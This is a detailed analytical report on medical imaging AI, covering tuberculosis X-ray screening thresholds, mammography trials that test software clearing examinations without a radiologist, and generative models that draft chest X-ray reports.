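Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people and 80 of them have tuberculosis, which is close to the rate implied by the Ugandan figures. At a threshold of 0.5, the software flags 63 of the 80, along with 516 of the 9,920 people without the disease, so the programme needs 579 sputum tests. At 0.1, it flags 72 of the 80 and 1,627 of the others, which raises the number of tests to 1,699. For simplicity, the example assumes that everyone can produce sputum and that the test is always right.

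| Per 10,000 people screened | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sputum tests used | 579 | 1,699 |
| Sputum tests saved, compared with testing everyone | 9,421 | 8,301 |
| Cases found | 63 | 72 |
| Cases missed | 17 | 8 |

At the lower threshold, the programme finds nine more cases but uses 1,120 more tests, or roughly 125 tests for each extra case. At the higher threshold, it finds one case for every nine tests. A programme with few test cartridges may find more tuberculosis by keeping the threshold at 0.5 and screening more people.

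Cheaper tests make a lower threshold easier to afford. In March 2026 WHO recommended portable tests that cost less than half as much as many existing ones, according to allAfrica's *WHO Recommends New Diagnostic Tools to Help End TB*. But money is short, and The Global Fund's *The TB Quarterly Update* (2026) suggests starting with X-rays and software to use fewer cartridges.

### What happens to people below the threshold

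The 83% of people screened who scored below 0.1 did not give sputum. For the table's last row, Sung and colleagues assumed that 0.1% of this group had tuberculosis, and they support that figure with data from another Ugandan study that tested everyone.

If the true figure were 0.3%, the estimated rate for Uganda as a whole, the programme would miss 25 cases per 10,000 people at the lower threshold instead of 8, and 34 at the higher one instead of 17. Sensitivity would fall to 74.5% and 65.6% respectively. The programme would still find the same number of cases, so it could not detect the difference from its own records.

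Testing a random sample of the people the software scored low would help estimate how many of them have tuberculosis. In a sample of 5,000, a programme would expect about five cases if the rate is 0.1% and about 15 if it is 0.3%. That is a lot of tests for a poor programme, but a national health ministry or a donor could pay for them once per country.

In Uganda, 6,681 people who scored below 0.1 had been coughing for at least two weeks but were not asked for sputum. Testing everyone like them would require about 1,265 tests per 10,000 people screened, slightly more than lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 would require. The number of cases this would find is unknown.

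WHO lists the software's inability to detect diseases other than tuberculosis as a drawback, and its panel had no data on products that look for several diseases at once. About 95% of the Ugandans with a valid sputum result tested negative, and some of them will have had another lung disease. Unless a clinician looks at the X-ray, a person with lung cancer could test negative for tuberculosis and leave with the cancer undetected.

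The panel considered this more serious for some groups than for others. An ill patient who comes to a clinic expects an explanation, and WHO's definition of triage includes investigating other causes when tuberculosis looks unlikely. Someone stopped at a market by a screening team has no such expectation and would not otherwise have had an X-ray. That defence of using software alone fails where a radiologist would otherwise have read the film, as may be the case for visa screening in a rich country such as the Emirates.

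### Why each programme needs its own threshold

The same score can mean different things in different people. Tuberculosis leaves scars that raise the score long after the infection has gone. In Uganda, 48% of people previously treated for tuberculosis scored 0.5 or more, compared with 5% of everyone else. *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding* reports that staff in a Manila programme noticed the same pattern and found that the software could mistake nipple shadows for disease.

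Age has a similar effect. Ugandans aged 40 and over were almost three times as likely as younger people to score at least 0.1, but no more likely to have tuberculosis. Men had the disease about four times as often as women. As a result, a man under 40 with a score of 0.47 and a woman of 40 or over with a score of 0.89 had the same estimated 2% chance of a positive test.

Sung and colleagues tried separate thresholds for four groups defined by age and sex. Sensitivity rose from 75.0% to 76.9% with no loss of specificity. In a programme with 80 cases per 10,000 people, that would mean finding one or two more cases for every 10,000 people screened. The gain is small, but it requires little extra work because staff already record age and sex. The thresholds still need testing on new patients, because the researchers chose and evaluated them on the same data.

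HIV can lower the software's scores, because a weakened immune system often produces fewer of the cavities that make tuberculosis easy to recognise. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues, 2026), a review with a co-author from WHO, warns that tuberculosis can look unusual on the X-rays of people with HIV, which may affect sensitivity. The Mozambican study took place among patients with advanced HIV, and the national programme had adopted the maker's threshold of 0.5 until it could calibrate its own. Doctors there looked at the X-rays themselves and ordered tests without relying on the score.

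The form of the image also affects the software's scores. *Bridging the analog divide* describes a test of Genki, which can read photographs of printed X-ray films, on 1,466 images from Ho Chi Minh City. The photographs scored higher than digital files of the same X-rays, although the software separated people with and without tuberculosis about equally well on both. A clinic that set its threshold on digital files and then switched to photographs would send more people for sputum tests. Software updates can have similar effects. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* that nobody had independently compared the versions of that product before.

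Published specificity figures are also hard to compare between countries. At a sensitivity of 90%, earlier studies of qXR found specificities from below 50% to 62%, far lower than in Uganda. Sung and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of participants. The earlier studies counted only people with symptoms or abnormal X-rays, whereas the Ugandan figure includes tens of thousands of people with clear lungs, whom the software easily rules out.

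According to Nguyen and colleagues, WHO advises programmes to choose a target sensitivity, then run a short study on the people they normally screen to find the threshold that meets it and count how many sputum tests that threshold requires. Programmes should repeat the check after any substantial software update. In a South African survey that Sung and colleagues cite, the threshold had to be as low as 0.18 to reach 90% sensitivity.

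In *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*, Min (2026) describes how a Médecins Sans Frontières project in Manila set the software's referral threshold by the number of people it could test. The project began at 25 on a scale of 0 to 100, which matched the 35% of people its radiologists had been referring for sputum tests. After two weeks the software was referring 37.5%, so the team raised the threshold to 28. Eight months later the team raised it again, to 32.

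| Per 10,000 people screened in Manila | Before the last change | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 28 | 32 |
| People referred for a sputum test | 3,260 | under 2,500 |
| Cases found | 490 | 420 |

Min presents the adjustments as a way to improve efficiency and staff confidence, and the project found 633 cases among 14,739 people. But if the people screened before and after the last change were alike, the programme missed about one more case for every 11 referrals it avoided. In the Ugandan example, the ratio is one more missed case for about 125 tests avoided. Tuberculosis was much more common among the people screened in Manila, so raising the threshold there probably led to more missed cases for each test avoided. The team may have had no choice if it could not process more tests. But a referral rate predicts only the laboratory's workload, so a programme that sets its threshold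 by that rate does not know what share of cases it is missing.

### Why children still need a human reader

In 2025, WHO did not extend its recommendation to children under 15, and nothing it has published in 2026 appears to change that. In children, the typical sign of tuberculosis is swollen lymph nodes in the chest, whereas adults more often have cavities in the lungs. One of the Manila staff said the software would entirely miss tuberculosis in a child whose X-ray made it very likely.

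*Contribution of artificial intelligence to the imaging diagnosis of pediatric pulmonary tuberculosis*, a small Brazilian study of 179 children, reports that CAD4TB flagged 13 of the 25 whose tuberculosis a laboratory had confirmed, a sensitivity of 52%. The researchers chose the threshold using those same children, which tends to make the software look more accurate. Software trained on children's X-rays may do better. *Computer-aided detection for radiological disease severity classification on chest radiograph in children* notes that the makers of CAD4TB and qXR, the two products it examined, had not specifically trained them on such images.

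### What hospitals and breast screening could copy

WHO's approval method would suit any software that reads images without a radiologist. WHO relied on tests by independent evaluators, required that makers have no access to the test images, and hid the brand names from its panel. It also limited the recommendation to the ages and types of X-ray that the evidence covered. A hospital or breast screening programme could likewise set its target for sensitivity first, find the threshold that meets it in its own patients, and recheck that threshold after every software update.

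The sputum test corrects false alarms, but no equivalent test catches disease missed when software rules it out. A person with tuberculosis who scores below the threshold is no better protected than a woman whose cancer the software clears. Biopsy in breast screening also corrects only false alarms. For a general chest X-ray, no single test could confirm or exclude all the diseases the film might show.

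WHO could accept those misses because the software checks for one disease and often works where nobody would have read the X-ray. A low score means only that the person does not need a sputum test under the programme's rules, whereas a hospital X-ray that the software clears gets a report that the whole chest looks normal. European breast screening also looks for a single disease, but the software there would usually replace two readers.

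Hospitals and breast screening programmes keep the image, so if the software clears an examination, a radiologist can still read it later without calling the patient back. To check someone the software had cleared, a tuberculosis team working in a market would have to find the person again and ask for sputum.

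## What the mammography trials show about unread examinations

No published mammography trial appears to have left any examination unread. AITIC, a Spanish trial of 31,301 women, comes closest, because its researchers could work out what would have happened if software had cleared the 64% of examinations it scored lowest. Of the 198 cancers that two radiologists found without AI, 11 were in examinations that nobody would have read. MASAI, PRAIM and ScreenTrustCAD are larger, but they tested software working alongside radiologists, so their detection rates are not evidence that examinations can safely go unread.

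| Trial | Women | Who read the images that the software scored as low-risk? | Would any examination have gone unread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | 105,915 | One radiologist | No |
| PRAIM, Germany | 461,818 | Two radiologists | Only in a later calculation |
| ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden | 55,581 | Two radiologists | Only in the comparison with AI alone |
| AITIC, Spain | 31,301 | Two radiologists, in the comparison strategy | Yes, under the AI strategy |

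### AITIC in Córdoba

Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, assessed each examination in two ways. In one, two radiologists read it independently without AI. In the other, software called Transpara scored it from 1 to 10. Examinations scoring 1 to 7 counted as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with the software's help. The trial's registry entry, Maimónides Biomedical Research Institute of Córdoba's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, already gives 7 as the cut-off, so the researchers do not seem to have chosen it to suit the results.

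The women were 50 to 71 years old and attended routine screening between March 2022 and January 2024. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the counts:

| | Double reading without AI | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations nobody reads | 0 | 19,917 |
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 (6.3 per 1,000) | 228 (7.3 per 1,000) |
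| Recall rate | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% |

The AI strategy cut the number of readings by 63.6% and found 15.2% more cancers. It also recalled 14.8% more women, with a confidence interval from 9.0% to 20.6%. The whole interval is above the 5% non-inferiority margin that Elías-Cabot and colleagues had set for the relative difference, so the strategy did not meet the non-inferiority criterion for recall. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* incorrectly reports that it did. The strategy recalled about 190 more healthy women and found 30 more cancers.

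### Where the extra cancers came from

All of the extra cancers must have come from the 11,384 examinations that radiologists read with AI support, because software cannot find a cancer in an examination it clears.

The two strategies together found 252 cancers, of which 54 were found only by the AI strategy and 24 only by ordinary double reading. Of those 24, 11 were in cleared examinations. In the other 13 cases, radiologists had read the examination with the software's help and had not recalled the woman. So in the examinations that radiologists read under both strategies, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 187 to 228, while in the cleared examinations the number fell from 11 to zero.

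A programme could adopt either change without the other. The trial measured the results in the first and third rows of the table below. The other rows follow from its counts if radiologists would have performed the same in each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Readings | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists read everything without AI | 62,602 | 198 |
| Software clears low scores, two radiologists read the rest without AI | 22,768 | 187 |
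| Software clears low scores, two radiologists read the rest with AI | 22,768 | 228 |
| One radiologist reads low scores, two read the rest with AI | 42,685 | about 234 |
| Two radiologists read everything, with AI for high scores only | 62,602 | 239 |

The second row shows the effect of rule-out alone. Detected cancers fell from 198 to 187, a 5.6% drop that exceeds the trial's 5% margin even before allowing for chance. The strategy passed its test on detection because AI-supported reading of the other examinations more than made up for the loss.

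The fourth row depends on a detail from the software's maker. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) reports that 91% of the missed cancers had been noticed by only one of the two readers, which fits ten of the 11. A single reader would on average have caught about six. ScreenPoint Medical reasonably takes the 91% figure as a sign that the cancers were subtle, but it also compares 11 cancers missed with AI to 54 missed without it. The comparable figure for the AI strategy is 24, which includes cancers missed after a radiologist looked at the image, because those women are no better off.

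The table also contains the best argument for rule-out. If one radiologist read the 19,917 low-scoring examinations, they would find about six more cancers, or one for every 3,300 readings. Ordinary double reading in Córdoba found one for every 316 readings. A programme without enough radiologists could probably find more cancers by having them read other examinations instead, such as those of women it does not yet invite. Where there are enough radiologists, using rule-out would mean missing about six cancers to save money.

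Clearing examinations cannot explain the rise in recalls either, since nobody recalls a woman whose examination the software has cleared. Part of the explanation may be how Córdoba decides on recalls. According to *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, an earlier study of the same programme, it recalls a woman if either reader wants to, with no consensus meeting or arbitration, so every false alarm that the software prompts in one reader becomes a recall. Arbitration might have avoided some of the extra recalls, but it might also have dismissed some of the ten cancers that only one reader noticed.

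### How far 198 cancers can take the argument

The software cleared 11 of the 198 cancers, so its true miss rate could be as high as about 9%. Even if it had cleared none, the true rate could have been up to 1.5% by the 3/n rule. In a programme of 100,000 women with the same cancer rate, the software would clear about 35 detectable cancers at the observed rate, and could clear nearly 60.

The software performed far better than random selection, which would have put about 126 of the 198 cancers among the cleared examinations. But an upper bound of 9% exceeds even the five-point margin for sensitivity that the British evaluation of Google's software used.

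These figures cover only cancers found at the time of screening. OncoDaily notes that the trial's paired design cannot show an effect on interval cancers. No group of women had only the AI strategy. The researchers could still follow the 19,917 women and count how many developed interval cancers. That count would show a cleared woman's risk of interval cancer, but not how much harm clearing had done, because double reading would also have missed most of these cancers.

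### Most of the missed cancers were in 3D images

Of the women in AITIC, 17,333 had ordinary two-dimensional mammograms and 13,968 had three-dimensional tomosynthesis. The software cleared a similar share of each, 62.1% and 65.5%, but nine of the 11 cancers in the examinations it cleared were in tomosynthesis. That is about one cancer per 1,000 cleared tomosynthesis examinations and one per 5,400 cleared mammograms. If cancer had been equally likely in every cleared examination, nine or more of the 11 would have been in tomosynthesis only about 2% of the time.

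For ordinary mammograms, the AI strategy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and raised the recall rate by 1.3 percentage points, but for tomosynthesis neither rate changed much. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* wrongly describes the results as consistent across both types of imaging. A programme that uses tomosynthesis would have saved two-thirds of its readings, but without the rise in detection that, across the whole trial, offset the cancers the AI cleared.

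*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a retrospective Norwegian study with more favourable results. Of 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations, clearing about 70% without a radiologist would have missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Schiaffino and colleagues, writing for the European Society of Breast Imaging before either result came out, found too little evidence to recommend AI for tomosynthesis. A programme that wants to try rule-out has good reason to begin with ordinary mammograms and keep radiologists reading tomosynthesis.

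### What PRAIM adds to the case for Vara's certificate

ScreenPoint Medical acknowledges that its certificate does not cover rule-out. Vara's product is the one certified for rule-out, and the evidence for it comes partly from PRAIM, a study in which radiologists read every examination.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed women at 12 German sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Vara's software tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal in the worklist. It also had a "safety net", which warned radiologists who had just called a highly suspicious examination normal and showed them the area in question. Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and the recall rate was slightly lower with AI. They diagnosed 204 cancers after accepting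 a safety-net warning.

For rule-out, the normal tag matters more. The software tagged 262,055 examinations (56.7%) as normal, and radiologists found 45 cancers among them. The result looks much better than AITIC's:

| | AITIC | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations the software called normal | 63.6% | 56.7% |
| Cancers radiologists found among them | 11 of 198 (5.6%) | 45 of 2,881 (1.6%) |
| Examinations called normal per cancer | about 1,800 | about 5,800 |
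| Upper bound on the share of cancers lost | about 9% | about 2% |

Tomosynthesis probably explains most of the gap, since PRAIM used only two-dimensional mammograms and the AITIC figure for those alone was one cancer in 5,400. PRAIM therefore provides no evidence for using AI to clear tomosynthesis examinations, although Vara's product is certified to analyse them.

The count of 45 may also be too low. The two radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 examinations tagged as normal when at least one of them used Vara's viewer, and 2.3 when neither did. Chance could just about explain the difference, as could differences between the two sets of women, who were not chosen at random. Radiologists may also look less carefully at an image once software has tagged it as normal. At the higher rate, the tagged examinations would have yielded about 61 cancers instead of 45, which is still only 2.1%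 of the total.

Eisemann and colleagues simulated rule-out by treating every tagged examination as unread, a scenario they call "fictitious". Detection remained 16.7% higher than without AI, recall fell by 15.0% and the number of readings by 56.7%. Vara's *PRAIM*, an article on the company's website, presents this as "a practical path forward".

Letting software clear examinations without a radiologist reduces recalls, an advantage that arguments about workload tend to overlook. Radiologists in PRAIM recalled 3,067 women whose examinations the software had tagged as normal, and 45 of them had cancer. Clearing those examinations would have spared about 67 healthy women a recall for each cancer missed.

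As in AITIC, the rise in detection comes from the examinations that radiologists still read. The researchers thought of the scenario after seeing the data, and they had to assume that radiologists would read the remaining examinations as they did in the study. With more than half of the normal examinations removed, cancers would be over twice as common among the rest, and nobody knows how that would affect the readers. The scenario also had two radiologists read every remaining examination, whereas the certificate requires only one.

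Radiologists chose when to use Vara's viewer, and some used it for examinations tagged as normal but switched to other software for the difficult ones. The researchers call the resulting bias in the main comparison severe and changed their analysis to correct for it. Their checks suggest that the correction worked, but a randomised trial would not have needed one. The count of cancers among tagged examinations depends less on the correction because it includes women from both groups.

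Vara updated the product ten times during the study and replaced the AI models three times, so PRAIM's results average over several versions, and the version now on sale may differ from all of them. PRAIM's second author, Stefan Bunk, is Vara's co-founder and technology chief, and RT Medical reports that Vara funded the study. Vara's earlier German study proposed clearing normal examinations "without discarding the final oversight of the radiologists", according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI*, but the new certificate removes that oversight for individual images.

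PRAIM is therefore good evidence that, on ordinary mammograms from German women aged 50 to 69, Vara's software rarely tags a mammogram as normal when radiologists can see a cancer on it. It doesn't show whether women are as safe when nobody reads the mammograms tagged as normal, because it has not reported interval cancers. Eisemann and colleagues promised analyses after two to three years of follow-up. The last women had their mammograms in February 2023, so the data should exist by now, but no results appear to have been published.

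In PRAIM, radiologists using Vara's viewer spent an average of 39 seconds on an examination tagged as normal and 67 seconds on any other. Leaving unread the 59% of their examinations that were tagged as normal would have saved about 46% of their reading time. At 39 seconds each, the 3,300 readings needed to find one more cancer in Córdoba would take a radiologist about 36 hours, and longer for tomosynthesis.

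### MASAI and interval cancers

MASAI is the only one of the four trials with a randomised comparison of interval cancers. It used version 1.7.0 of the same product as AITIC, according to *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026), but applied a more cautious rule to the scores. According to Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*, one radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10.

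ecancer reports that 82 of 53,043 women in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000) developed interval cancers over two years, compared with 93 of 52,872 in the group without AI (1.76 per 1,000). The confidence interval allowed for a rate up to 18% higher with AI, so the trial narrowly met the 20% non-inferiority margin that Gommers and colleagues had set. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

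The trial is strong evidence that one radiologist with this software can replace two for most women. It is much weaker evidence about replacing the last radiologist, because a radiologist still read every low-scoring image and could recall the woman. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, and her colleagues say it does not justify replacing staff, according to El País' *El cribado con ayuda de la IA mejora la detección temprana* (2026). They also think knowing the software's level of suspicion probably influenced the radiologists. If a low score makes a radiologist less attentive, the single reading in MASAI may have been closer to no reading than it seems. The main results cannot show whether this happened, because they combine all scores.

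If all 11 of the cancers cleared in AITIC, the Córdoba trial, had surfaced before the women's next screen, they would have added 0.35 interval cancers per 1,000 women. MASAI's 20% margin, applied to its control group, allows an increase of the same size, so clearing examinations could have used up the entire margin on its own. Nobody has measured the net effect, but it might well be favourable, because some of the 11 would probably have been found only at the next screen and AI support for the other examinations would have prevented some interval cancers.

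The MASAI researchers could narrow the uncertainty without a new trial by publishing how many cancers the single radiologist found among women who scored 1 to 7, and how many interval cancers followed in that group. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that Lång's team plans to compare low-risk with high-risk examinations and to review the interval cancers.

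Some women whose mammograms are cleared by software without a radiologist will develop interval cancers however good the software is, because many such cancers leave no sign on the earlier mammogram. A programme that starts clearing examinations this way should compare its total interval cancer rate with the rate before the change, and have radiologists re-read the earlier mammograms of women who developed these cancers, mixed with those of healthy women.

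### Software reading alone

ScreenTrustCAD, at a Stockholm hospital, compared two radiologists with several other arrangements on the same women. AuntMinnie gives the number of cancers each one found:

| Arrangement | Cancers found, out of 269 |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| AI alone | 246 |

AI alone was non-inferior to two radiologists, detecting 246 cancers to their 250, and recalled 47% fewer women. It missed 23 cancers that the radiologists found, and found 19 that they missed. Those 23 women had further tests because two radiologists read every examination in the trial. If the AI had been the only reader, they would have received a normal result.

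The trial tested software that decided whom to recall, not rule-out software. The software treated an examination as normal unless it looked suspicious enough for further tests, and 23 of 250 cancers were lost. That would be a poor result for rule-out software, which clears only the least suspicious examinations and leaves the uncertain ones to radiologists. Many of the 23 cancers may have had intermediate scores, in which case rule-out software would have sent them to a radiologist.

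Fredrik Strand, the study's senior author, concluded from ScreenTrustCAD and the early MASAI results that AI can now "assist and replace" radiologists' reads. The MASAI researchers do not go that far. His conclusion is fair for replacing one of the two readers, but the evidence on replacing both conflicts. In *Strategies for integrating artificial intelligence into mammography screening programmes*, Fisches and colleagues simulated Vara's software on 1.66 million German examinations and estimated that AI alone would have found 6.37 cancers per 1,000, compared with 6.32 in the actual programme. The earlier German study of more than a million mammograms found AI alone less accurate than radiologists. According to the European Society of Radiology's *Possible strategies for use of AI in screen-reading of mammograms*, Norwegian researchers estimated the effects of 11 arrangements and concluded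 that recalling women on the AI score alone was not reasonable but that sorting examinations was promising.

Fisches and colleagues also simulated using AI only to clear normal examinations. This was the only one of their seven strategies that showed no potential to improve the programme's results. Vara paid for the study, which makes the finding more credible, and AITIC's figures also support it. The best results came from letting software decide the cases it was confident about, both normal and suspicious, and leaving the rest to radiologists. On the German data, this strategy found 6.85 cancers per 1,000 with 84% less reading.

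Simulations of rule-out have tended to give better results than AITIC. *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes a 2020 Swedish simulation on 547 women with cancer and 6,817 without. The software could send many women to a "no radiologist" stream without missing any cancer that radiologists would have detected. Radiologists had not found all 547 cancers at screening, but even if they had, zero misses would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 0.5%. The miss rate in AITIC, which later used different software on live examinations with many 3D images, was 5.6%.

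### Dense breasts and younger women

Dense breast tissue and tumours both look white on a mammogram, so dense tissue can hide tumours from software as well as from radiologists. In PRAIM, AI support raised detection by 18.7% in women with dense breasts and by 16.6% in other women. Detection rose by 12.1% for women in their fifties and by 22.6% for women in their sixties. In MASAI, sensitivity was also higher with AI across age and density groups.

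These results are about AI-supported reading, and they could hold even if the software were more likely to miss cancers in dense breasts. Checking this requires a breakdown, by breast density, of the cancers in examinations the software called normal. AITIC had 11 such cancers, which is too few. PRAIM had 45, which might be enough to reveal a large difference, and its researchers could publish a breakdown because they recorded density for nearly every woman. Until someone publishes one, a programme could have radiologists read all examinations of dense breasts, about a third of those in PRAIM, though it would lose some of the time saved.

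Neither AITIC nor PRAIM included women under 50, whose breasts are denser on average. Marina Álvarez Benito, one of the AITIC researchers, says in Europa Press' *La IA incrementa en un 15% la tasa de detección de cáncer* that the capacity AI frees could be used to extend screening to other age groups, as European guidelines now recommend. But the trials do not show that software can safely clear younger women's mammograms without a radiologist.

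### Are the extra cancers worth finding?

Screening finds some cancers that would never have caused symptoms, which is called overdiagnosis. Treating these cancers does harm with no benefit. The suspected main source of overdiagnosis is ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that are confined to the milk ducts and may or may not become invasive.

Critics can point out that many of the extra cancers found with AI are in situ. In PRAIM, ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women and invasive cancer from 4.8 to 5.2, so more than half of the additional cancers were DCIS. Among the invasive cancers, slow-growing grade 1 tumours rose by 30%, while the most aggressive, grade 3, fell by 29%. AITIC's strategy found 35% more in-situ cancers and 10.1% more invasive ones, or about 14 and 16 of the 30 extra cancers.

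The counterargument is that some in-situ cancers become invasive, so finding one early can prevent a more dangerous cancer later. If so, interval cancers should become rarer. The MASAI results give this some support. The AI group had 75 invasive interval cancers and the other group had 89, while large or locally advanced interval cancers numbered 38 and 48. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

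MASAI's sensitivity figures imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening in the AI group and 262 in the other group, a difference of 76. The AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. The other 65 or so would either have been found at a later screen or never have caused harm. If most would have been found later, the AI group should have fewer cancers at its next screen. MASAI covered a single round, so it can't show which explanation accounts for most of them, but the researchers intend to look at the following round.

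Clearing examinations without a radiologist cannot cause overdiagnosis and may prevent a little of it. Overdiagnosis still matters here because defenders of rule-out offset the cancers it misses against the extra ones that AI finds in other women. In AITIC, the net gain was 30 cancers, but only about 16 excluding in-situ disease. The 11 women whose cancers the software cleared also gain nothing from someone else's earlier diagnosis. A programme should therefore first consider whether it could use AI support while radiologists still read every examination, and accept the missed cancers only if it has too few radiologists to do so.

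### No programme has switched it on

As of early October 2026, about five weeks after Vara announced its certificate, no screening programme appears to have begun clearing mammograms without a radiologist. The next large trial will not test this. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* describes a three-year study of nearly 700,000 women at 30 British sites. The study will examine whether one specialist with AI can replace two for most images, as MASAI did in Sweden, and NHS England promises that a specialist will still see every scan.

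## Systems that write the whole report or act as agents

Rule-out software determines only whether an examination is clearly normal. Newer systems write the report, including what is wrong, where it is and whether it has changed, and some may also arrange the next scan. The FDA does not appear to have authorised any product that drafts a whole chest X-ray report from the image. The companies closest to a launch all have a radiologist finalise every report, so their evidence shows, at most, that AI helps radiologists.

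These companies started with chest X-rays. A screening mammogram leads to one decision, whether to recall the woman, so a score with a threshold gives a screening programme most of what it needs and is much easier to test than a written report.

### How a model turns an image into a report

Most report writers are vision-language models, which take in images as well as text and produce text. An image encoder divides the X-ray into small squares and converts each one into a list of numbers describing what it contains. A connecting layer translates those numbers into the form in which a language model handles words. The language model then writes the report one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it calculates how probable every possible next word is, given the image, its instructions and the words it has already written, and chooses a likely one. In symbols, for a report with words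 w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on:

P(report | image) = P(w₁ | image) × P(w₂ | w₁, image) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂, image) × …

To train the model, developers show it millions of X-rays with radiologists' reports and adjust it to make the radiologists' words more probable. This teaches it to write what a radiologist would probably have written, which is usually but not always what the image shows. For example, radiologists often write that a finding is unchanged since the last film, so a model can learn to write this about a patient who has no earlier film. Carey reports in *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* that Warren Gefter gave this example at RSNA's 2025 meeting, along with a chest X-ray report that described an artificial hip. Developers can train the model further on radiologists' corrections, as Cognita does.

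Foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks, can also produce simpler output than a full report. In September 2026 DeepHealth announced FDA clearance for a chest X-ray product built on one. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) says the product detects suspected abnormalities and shows where they are. Testers can compare those marks with an expert's, which is far simpler than judging free text. The clearance of one product built on a foundation model is therefore not evidence for another that writes reports.

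### Cognita, Aidoc and the breakthrough designation

The FDA gave breakthrough designation to Cognita CXR in March 2026 and to Aidoc's First Read in June. Palmer (2026) reports in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* that Stanford researchers founded Cognita and that Radiology Partners, the largest radiology practice in the US, bought it in late 2025.

Cognita's parent company, Mosaic Clinical Technologies, says that licensed radiologists review and finalise the software's findings. Aidoc told MedTech Dive that a radiologist must sign every report that First Read drafts.

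The designation gives a company a faster review and more contact with the FDA, but designated devices must still meet the agency's standards for safety and effectiveness before they go on sale, according to the FDA's *Breakthrough Devices Program*. By September 2024 the FDA had authorised 95 of the 933 devices it had designated, or about 10%, according to FDA Law Blog's *Knock, Knock. Who’s There?* (2024). Many of the others were probably still in development.

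First Read's designation is also limited to its use for four life-threatening findings, although Aidoc expects the software to report on more than 100. The designation does not represent the FDA's opinion of the other findings, and Aidoc has declined to publish the full list.

Companies cannot yet sell these tools in the US, but radiology practices already use them in research studies approved by ethics boards. Palmer reports that Hartford HealthCare, a hospital group in Connecticut, planned to try First Read in its emergency departments and intensive care units from the summer of 2026. Barry Stein, its chief clinical innovation officer, expected the most benefit there because those clinicians are used to looking at X-rays themselves. Any hospital running such a trial needs to decide whether clinicians can see a draft report before a radiologist signs it. An emergency doctor who treats a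 patient based on an unsigned draft is relying on the software, even if a radiologist corrects the report an hour later.

The companies' own results are hard to interpret. Mosaic reports "enhanced detection of up to 16% - 65% for certain significant findings" and 18% greater efficiency. It does not say which findings it means, or whether the gains are relative or in percentage points.

*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (November 2026) reports that the company's drafting software cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot study. In another internal test, the drafts included 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed. That figure doesn't count the abnormalities that the radiologist found and the drafts missed, or those that the drafts invented. Without those numbers, nobody can tell whether the software would make reports more accurate overall.

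### How good the drafts are

The most quoted result comes from a model trained on about 8 million pairs of chest X-rays and reports. According to Hughes, it detected 95.3% of pneumothoraces (collapsed lungs), and radiologists accepted 70.5% of its reports without changes, compared with 73.3% of reports written by other radiologists. Hughes names neither the paper nor the model. The source is probably a 2025 study in the journal *Radiology* led by Eun Kyoung (Amy) Hong, a chest radiologist at Stanford. Without the model's name and version, a hospital cannot tell whether a product is the model in the study.

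Radiologists wanted to change more than a quarter of their colleagues' reports, so many of the changes must have been about wording or emphasis. The acceptance rate is therefore a poor measure of safety. A reader might reject a sound report for its style, or miss a nodule and accept a report that leaves it out. The sensitivity of 95.3% is easier to interpret, because it means the model would miss 47 of every 1,000 collapsed lungs. That may be tolerable in a draft that a radiologist checks against the image, but it would be a serious weakness in software that issued the report itself.

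Readers also preferred the model's reports to those of both radiologists and GPT-4Vision in 60% of cases. GPT-4Vision is a general-purpose model from 2023, so this comparison gives almost no evidence about the general-purpose models of 2026.

Hong has since compared four models, two of them agent-based, one built for radiology reports and one general-purpose. According to RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*, between 28% and 67% of each model's reports were acceptable, and between 5% and 55% contained invented content. The article does not name the models, so a hospital cannot use the figures to choose between them, but they show that a good result for one model is not evidence that another will perform well.

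Hong told Palmer that the more than ten models she has evaluated tend to be weak at measuring findings and locating them precisely. Their strengths depend largely on whether their training images came from outpatient centres, emergency rooms or intensive care. A model trained mostly on outpatients could therefore do badly on films crowded with tubes and wires.

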